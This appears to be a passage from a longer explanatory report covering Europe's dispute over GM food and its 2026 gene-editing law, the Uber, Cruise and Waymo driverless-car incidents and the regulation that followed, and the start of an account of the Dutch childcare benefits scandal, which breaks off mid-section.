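The Royal Society gave its verdict in May 1999, too late to affect what shops did. In February the prime minister's office had said that Tony Blair was happy to eat GM food, and the *Daily Mirror* put him on its front page as "The Prime Monster". POST (2000), the British Parliament's science office, compared newspapers that campaigned on the issue with those that did not. Both groups published about the same amount, but the campaigning papers started earlier, ran more dramatic headlines and gave more of their space to comment. Just Food reported a survey by the market researcher Mintel in which the share of British consumers who named GM food as their biggest food worry rose from 36% in 1998 to 47% in 1999. The supermarket chain Iceland had already removed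 GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. In spring 1999 Sainsbury, Tesco and the other large chains announced that they would do the same, and the British branches of Unilever and Nestlé followed.

### The moratorium and the new rules

A 1990 EU directive already regulated modified crops. A company applied in one member state, and if other states objected, national officials and then ministers voted on the application. The EU authorised nine crops between 1994 and 1998, according to the American trade negotiators' *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (USTR, 2006). In February 1997 Austria banned a maize that the EU had just approved. The European Commission did not challenge the ban, and other countries began to impose their own.

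Approvals stopped after October 1998, though no law ordered this de facto moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The Commission could have approved some crops when ministers failed to agree, but it chose not to. The moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

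Meanwhile, the EU wrote the rules those governments wanted. Directive 2001/18 required an environmental risk assessment for each crop before release and monitoring afterwards, and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 required labels on food made from modified crops, even if it contained no modified DNA, as with refined oil. Producers didn't have to label accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. The regulations also required companies to record where modified material came from and where it went. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on modified feed needed no label, which was a large exception because so much of the imported soya went to livestock.

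The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", and that six countries had banned EU-approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval for them. Its ruling changed little on farms. Several governments kept their bans, and in 2015 the EU let governments forbid cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that the crops were dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two more, soon did so.

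### StarLink in the United States

Americans also had a scare, and they had better cause for worry than Pusztai's potatoes gave. In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink, a modified maize made by Aventis, but only for animal feed and industrial use. StarLink produced an insect-killing protein that broke down slowly in digestion tests, as many food allergens do. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. Kraft recalled the shells, and other companies withdrew about 300 more products.

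The CDC tested blood from 28 people who had reported apparent allergic reactions and found no antibodies to the protein. The EPA's scientific advisers thought the test too uncertain to rule out an allergy. Aventis gave up its licence for StarLink and later joined a $110 million settlement with farmers who had lost sales.

The EPA stopped approving modified crops only for animal feed, which closed the gap that had let StarLink into food. Congress passed no comparable reform. In January 2001 the Food and Drug Administration proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new modified food, but it never finalized the proposal. Congress did not require labels until 2016, and then mainly to override a Vermont law. Most American shoppers kept buying modified food, even though they had eaten maize that regulators had barred from human food.

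### Why Europe?

BSE by itself does not explain Europeans' opposition to GM food, although the best-known explanation is that it destroyed their trust in food regulators. If it were the only cause, Britain should have been the most hostile country from the start. But when Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about GM food in the autumn of 1996, some months after Dorrell's statement, about two-thirds of Britons with an opinion supported it. Less than a third of Austrians with an opinion did, though their country had found no cases of BSE. British support fell to 47% by 1999 but was back at 63% in 2002, while French support fell from 54% in 1996 to 35% in 1999 and 30% in 2002.

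A subtler version has better evidence. In 2001 Marris, Wynne and colleagues published the results of 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants brought up BSE constantly, though few thought modified food would cause a similar disease. They used it as an example of how officials behave when they don't know the answer. *Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell et al., 1999) compared Eurobarometer with an American survey and found that Americans trusted their regulators far more than Europeans did. Ignorance explained little, because Europeans did better than Americans on basic questions about genetics.

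Modified soya also offered European shoppers no benefit. It made weeding easier for American farmers, but the margarine tasted and cost the same. Gaskell and colleagues found in the Eurobarometer data that people supported biotechnology in medicine but doubted its use in food, and that they rarely supported an application they thought useless, however safe. Knight and colleagues (2007) tested people's behaviour by selling fruit from roadside stalls in six countries, labelled as organic, ordinary, or modified and free of pesticide sprays. When the "modified" fruit was the cheapest, many customers bought it, including in Germany and Sweden. Several of Sandman's outrage factors were also present, since shoppers had not chosen the beans and a foreign company controlled them.

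Campaigners helped turn Europeans against genetically engineered soybeans. In October 1996, before most Europeans had heard of the beans, 300 organisations from 48 countries announced a boycott, according to Green Left's *Opposition grows to genetically engineered soybeans* (1996). A survey for Greenpeace that autumn found that 73% of German consumers would avoid such products. The result may be biased because a campaign group commissioned the survey, but food companies acted as if it were about right. Campaigning cannot fully explain the revolt, because campaigners also exposed StarLink, which involved a real regulatory failure and received television coverage, yet the American public showed little concern.

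American officials suspected Europe of protectionism. Graff and Zilberman argued in 2004 that Europe's chemical companies, which sold a lot of pesticide, stood to lose from crops that needed less of it. But several of these companies were developing modified crops themselves, and Europe kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified, because its livestock farmers needed the feed. Opinion surveys can't establish ministers' motives, but they do show that so many voters opposed modified food that even a government with no trade interest would have had an electoral reason to restrict it.

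The last possible explanation is the difference in legal traditions. Since 1986 American agencies have regulated modified crops under existing laws, on the principle that the finished product matters more than the method. Europe's 1990 directive covered crops because of how scientists had made them. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) disputes some writers' view that this difference comes from an old European caution, showing that American health and environmental rules were often stricter until about 1990. The voting procedure probably mattered more than any tradition. Public opinion made ministers want to reject modified crops, and a handful of European governments could stop every approval in the EU, while no American state could stop a federal one.

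### Fields, laboratories and Golden Rice

The EU allows its farmers to grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Planting peaked in 2013 at about 150,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, and has since fallen by more than half. Farmers elsewhere grow some 200 million hectares of modified crops. These crops are rare in Europe partly because farmers would struggle to find buyers and partly because of national bans. GMWatch, which opposes modified crops, attributes their rarity to consumers and the market but leaves out the bans.

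Research also shrank. The Commission's research centre reported in 2003 that applications for field trials had dropped by 76% since 1998, and that 39% of the organisations it surveyed had cancelled projects. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and gave up on crops meant only for Europe. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the development costs of complying with the EU's rules often come to several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. Many opponents of GM food had objected to the power of these companies.

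The effects reached countries with much less food. In 2002, during a severe shortage, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Its government cited health concerns and also feared losing exports to Europe if farmers planted the grain.

Golden Rice is the most bitterly disputed case. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, announced it in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and they meant it for poor countries where vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children. The Philippines approved it for planting only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India alone had already lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving it.

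That figure depends on the rice having been ready by 2002, and it was not. The first version had so little beta-carotene that researchers developed a second, announced in 2005, and one of the leading lines then yielded poorly in field trials. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that breeding problems like these delayed the rice more than activists did. EU rules also did not apply in the Philippines. European opposition made the politics harder and approvals slower and more expensive, but nobody has established how many years of delay it caused.

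### Misdirected or justified?

Critics of the European rules argue that Europe spent two decades guarding against a hazard it never found, and that it lost research and harvests and used more insecticide as a result. A 2010 European Commission review, covering 130 research projects over 25 years, concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The EU also exempts plants from its GM rules if breeders created them by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which alters their DNA at random. Klümper and Qaim (2014) pooled 147 studies and found that modified crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries.

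The fall in pesticide use came from the insect-resistant crops, so the averages overstate the benefits of the herbicide-tolerant ones. The National Academies committee also found no sign that modified crops had made American yields grow faster than before.

Many of the objections were about who had decided to put the beans in people's food, who would profit, and who would answer for a mistake, rather than about poisoning. According to a STEPS Centre briefing, much of the debate was "missing the real point" by "focusing on the detailed scientific and technical issues". Farmers who bought Monsanto's seed had to agree not to save any for the next year, which shifted control from them to the company.

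Evidence also supported the ecological worry. In trials on more than 200 British fields, whose main results appeared in 2003, researchers found fewer weeds, weed seeds and some kinds of insects in modified beet and spring oilseed rape than in the ordinary crops. Farmland birds eat those seeds and insects. For maize, the result was the reverse. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers could use on each crop, so regulating weedkillers might have protected the birds just as well as regulating genetic modification. In the United States, heavy reliance on Roundup later led to weeds that Roundup no longer kills.

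The labelling rules are fairly easy to defend because they addressed the complaint that British consumer groups had made in 1996. The moratorium is harder to defend because governments left applications undecided for more than five years without having to show that anything was wrong with the crops. Stricter safety tests did nothing about patents or corporate power, and their cost probably increased corporate power.

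### The law on new genomic techniques

The 2001 directive's drafters had not foreseen gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding a gene from another species. Scientists mostly do this with a tool called CRISPR. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. A breeder who made a mutation with CRISPR therefore needed full GM approval, even though one who caused the same mutation with radiation was exempt.

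Changing this took eight years. EU governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission delivered it in 2021 and proposed a law in July 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and governments reached a deal in December 2025. Parliament and the Council adopted the law on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July, but edited plants will stay under the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. Before then, the Commission must decide how authorities will check the plants, and it was still collecting comments on that in September.

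The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose few, limited changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the plants are exempt from the GM rules, and food made from them needs no GM label. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation. It also covers any edited plant designed to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, the traits of the soya and maize that arrived in the 1990s. The law's preamble cites resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to pollinators as reasons for treating these traits strictly.

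Public worry had faded well before the law changed. In a 2019 Eurobarometer that let people choose up to five food concerns, 27% of those who had heard of such issues picked GM ingredients, compared with 44% for antibiotic, hormone or steroid residues in meat. But by then some businesses relied on the old rules and defended them. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of food sold as "without genetic engineering", objects that category 1 abandons labelling, traceability and consumer choice. Its members also have a practical problem, because laboratories cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA.

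On 2 September 2026 Slovakia's government decided to challenge the law in court. The prime minister, Robert Fico, told reporters that he feared for people's health and that it was all just business again (Týden, 2026). By 23 September the Slovak case was before the Court of Justice, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others had filed a second in the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Neither case suspends the law by itself.

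Even if the law survives, breeders will have waited ten years from the court ruling for rules that fit gene editing. Crops with genes from other species, which started the dispute, remain under the 2001 directive, and according to the new law's preamble there is "no indication" that those requirements need to change.

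## Driverless car crashes, from Tempe to San Francisco

A driverless car detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software predicts where other road users will go, then steers and brakes accordingly. American companies first tested these cars on public roads with an employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and later removed the employee. The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and the states have regulated drivers, but this division works badly when software does the driving.

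In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and the state hardly changed its rules. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, badly injured a woman in San Francisco. Cruise lost its permits within weeks, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis the following year. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept operating in the city.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

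Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, some way from the nearest crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit her at 39 mph. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, spent a year and a half working out why the car didn't stop.

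According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It failed to predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even if it would reduce the severity, and relied on the operator to act. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because it worried that the two radar systems would interfere with each other.

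The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the video of its operators.

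The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide on charges. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the case back. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation.

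This result roughly follows the NTSB's order of causes, but the NTSB does not assign legal blame, and it found plenty wrong with the job Uber had given her. An article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. (Psychologists have run experiments on how people divide blame between a driver and an automated car.)

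#### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Both Uber's software and Volvo's could now brake in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. These changes dealt directly with the technical causes, but they applied only to Uber.

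Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's cars in 2016 after California's regulators ordered them off the road. Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's right to test in the state but did not change the rules for other companies. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, or to explain how they would keep that person alert. In November 2019, the NTSB complained that other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

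The National Transportation Safety Board asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing driverless cars and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require safety assessments from companies and evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report their crashes. This gives regulators better information, but it does not require anyone to check a company's precautions before its cars go on the road.

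The crash had more influence in Pennsylvania, where officials told the NTSB that it had significantly shaped the testing guidance they published that July. Under it, a company testing above 25 mph needed either two operators or one with extra training. Applying for a permit was still voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied.

In surveys by AAA, an American motoring organisation, the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% a few weeks after the Tempe crash, and was still 71% in early 2019. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in 2017 to let companies put many more driverless cars on the road, but it failed in the Senate in 2018. Several senators had objected to the bill before Herzberg's death, so the crash was at most one of the reasons it failed.

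### San Francisco before the Cruise crash

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) cites former employees who recall that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, became intent on expansion in 2023. Some had thought the cars were not ready because they froze at junctions or stopped when an emergency vehicle went past. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the launch and reduced the fleet when small problems appeared.

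San Francisco complained repeatedly about Cruise cars that broke down in traffic, blocked buses and trams, or signalled one way and went the other. Some residents disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on them, and others slashed the tyres. By August 2023 the fire department had recorded about 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way, for example by driving into an emergency scene or stopping in front of a fire station. Some accusations were unfair. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's head of transport, made inaccurate statements on a podcast about the data that companies shared with regulators, and the podcast later issued a correction.

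San Francisco had no power to refuse driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023, after more than six hours of public comment, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's police and fire departments had opposed the expansion. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners in favour, had been a lawyer at Cruise. He admitted there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers.

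The following night about ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach and blocked the street. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The fire department also said that two stalled Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied this and pointed to video that showed the ambulance had a way past. Cruise's relations with the city were already bad when its worst crash happened, less than eight weeks after the vote.

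### The crash and the missing footage

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. After it stopped, its software misclassified the collision as an impact from the side and began a manoeuvre meant to clear the road after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before it stopped again with her underneath.

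Cruise staff first focused on telling reporters that another driver had hit her. By the early hours of 3 October they had seen the full video and knew about the dragging, but Vogt and his head of communications decided not to add the dragging to the company's press statement. Cruise met several regulators that day. According to Mathews, a law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees played, or tried to play, the full video, that internet problems disrupted all but one of the meetings, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in conversation.

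The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, gives a harsher account. It states that the footage the DMV saw ended with the car's first stop and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video, and received it on 13 October. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging, the most serious fact about the crash, and did not tell the DMV, whether they meant to deceive it or hoped it would see the dragging in a video played over a faulty call.

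The DMV suspended Cruise for two reasons. It found the cars unsafe, because one had moved with a pedestrian underneath, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars. The DMV did not say whether it would have suspended Cruise for the crash alone. But the two reasons are closely connected, since a human driver had started the accident and the clearest failure of Cruise's technology was in the part of the video that the DMV had not seen.

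#### Recall, penalties and GM's exit

In November 2023, after taking its whole fleet off the road, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Vogt resigned that month, and Cruise soon dismissed nine other executives and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

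Regulators and prosecutors penalized Cruise more for concealing information than for the crash itself. Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 for withholding information. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. It paid $500,000 and avoided a trial by agreeing to cooperate and improve its compliance. It had also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews.

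Cruise's three government penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while GM had invested more than $10 billion in the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. These reasons were plausible, but Cruise had fallen behind its competitors partly because it had not carried a paying passenger for over a year.

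### Why Waymo kept operating

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, held the same kinds of permit as Cruise, and San Francisco officials had complained about both companies. But the DMV issues and suspends permits company by company, and in October 2023 Waymo had no comparable crash and faced no comparable accusation of concealment. Some of the public did not distinguish between the two companies, and in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo car and set it on fire.

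Regulators nevertheless let Waymo grow. The company drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a paper from the California State Assembly, and by September 2025 it provided over a million passenger trips a month in the state. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. In August 2026 the CPUC approved a safety plan for a wider service and a new type of vehicle.

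Waymo's main argument is its safety record. Up to June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those an average human driver would have had in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
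| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The company counts its cars' crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who caused them. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on similar roads and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those rows than they are.

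Waymo's own researchers developed this comparison in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), so outsiders have reason to check it. They can partly do so, because Waymo lists the public crash reports it used. Swiss Re, an insurer, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, though it also worked with Waymo.

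The average human driver is a fairly low standard because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The estimate of unreported crashes is national and may be wrong for particular cities. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that companies need far more miles before they can claim to prevent deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and only very large errors in the method could account for that difference.

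The advantage is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways and dangerous driving that does not end in a crash.

### School buses, a child and a cat

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo cars were driving past these buses. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

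Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, after updating their software. But on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had reported no collisions in these incidents in its recall filing, so the problem would not appear in a table of crash rates.

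On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Based on its modelling, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison does not cover whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, which is an important question for the investigations opened by NHTSA and the NTSB. In February, senators questioned Waymo's head of safety at a hearing in Washington.

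In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine of flowers and candles, and the story spread around the world. Human drivers also kill many cats, but then there is usually a driver to blame. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. The city could not hold a binding vote itself, because state agencies issue the permits. City officials had made the same complaint about who gets to decide before the California Public Utilities Commission's vote in 2023.

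### What California's new rules fixed

In 2024, a California bill to give cities some control over robotaxis failed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another that would have made companies report more incidents. Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1777, which allows police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The problem it addresses came up in September 2025, when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because there was no driver.

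On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted a full set of new regulations. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to move the cars manually.
- Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
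- Companies must report more about collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.
- Before commercial service, they must complete a set distance with a safety driver and then without one, and present a structured argument, known as a safety case, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending it altogether.

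The first two measures in the package are probably the best targeted, because they address complaints that San Francisco's firefighters were making before the Cruise crash. The problem had not gone away by December 2025, when a power cut darkened the city's traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped at junctions, adding to the jams.

None of the measures the DMV highlighted deals specifically with a car that moves after hitting someone. Companies may cover that danger in their safety cases, but only if their engineers think of it or the DMV notices that it is missing. California already banned companies from misrepresenting safety information, and the DMV used that ban against Cruise in 2023. Fuller reporting gives officials more data for checking a company's account, but most of that data still comes from the companies. In 2023, the DMV learned the truth because another agency happened to know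 it.

#### The freeway ban

Waymo started offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In May the same thing happened in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger wrote, in a post quoted by SFist (2026), that the car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway service, and in June it recalled its cars. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

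The fixes did not work, and on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and a video spread widely. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

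The California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways before anybody was hurt, but let them keep operating on ordinary streets. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the technical fault. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company soon issued two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand.

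## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority, which also paid out benefits, wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or marriages. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) mentions that the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, though researchers disagree about how many removals the debts caused. The first complaints came around 2010, but the public paid little attention until 2018. The government resigned in January 2021. Abroad, the case became a standard warning about algorithms in government, because a computer model had helped choose which parents to check.

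### Small mistakes, large debts

The Dutch state gives working parents an advance towards their childcare costs, and they pay the rest. The lowest earners get the most, so they also have the most to repay if something goes wrong. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, the cabinet argued in effect that the benefits office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

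In 2009 the benefits office asked the government's lawyer what to do about parents who had not paid their own share. The lawyer replied that the office could reduce the benefit and judge each case on its merits, but that cancelling the benefit was "arguable". The office chose to cancel it. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year and failed to pay €200 of her own share could therefore owe the full €10,000, although the money had already gone to the childminder. Officials later applied the same "all or nothing" rule to missing signatures and other minor errors. No law explicitly required the rule, but the Council of State upheld it for years, and officials then took those rulings to mean they had no choice.

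Parents in debt could normally ask for a repayment plan they could afford, but the office refused if it thought the debt came from "malice or gross negligence". Parents it refused had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they failed, the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. From 2012 to 2019, it put between 25,000 and 35,000 people in this category. When the ministry later checked a sample, it found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases, for example because there was no clear evidence or no properly recorded reason. A 2016 memo proposed automatically giving the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. The inquiry could not find out what happened to this proposal.

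### The hunt for fraud

In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians demanded a crackdown. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud. The benefits office got €25 million for extra checks and had to earn that amount back every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The gang had not claimed childcare benefit, but that benefit had more conditions than the others, so honest parents were more likely to have broken one.

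A new team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, targeted intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. If the benefits office suspected a childminding agency, it could stop payments to all the agency's clients, sometimes without warning and before looking at any of them individually. Senior officials assumed, without supporting data, that about 80% of such parents were in the wrong. The best-known case, CAF 11, involved an agency in Eindhoven. Investigators found no evidence of fraud there, yet the office pursued nearly 300 of the agency's clients.

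### The risk model

The benefits office also used software to select applications for checking, and expanded its use from 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored each application by its risk of being inaccurate. Its developers trained it on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it used several dozen indicators. An official examined the highest-scoring applications and could ask for more documents, but had no information about why a score was high. The model did not cancel anybody's benefit. It predicted errors in general rather than fraud, so a high score was weak evidence of dishonesty.

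One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Foreigners must be living in the country legally to qualify for the benefit, but the office could have checked that directly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

Officials also used nationality outside the model. They kept records of the second nationalities of some 1.4 million Dutch people for years after they should have deleted them. When they suspected fraud by a group of 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they searched for all roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

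### From complaints to resignation

By 2011, Parliament had discussed the clients of one agency, De Appelbloesem. In 2013 and 2014, several of them wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, about the sums they had to repay. His officials had warned that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents whom an agency had misled with offers of "free childcare", but nothing changed. Ministers assumed the complaints came from people involved in fraud. In addition, one ministry was responsible for the rules and another for applying them, so each could wait for the other to act.

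Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, represented many of the CAF 11 parents and could see that the office had treated them all alike. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, had told its managers much the same in March, but they did not follow her advice. In September Eric Wiebes, the state secretary (a junior minister) responsible, told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called "idiotic".

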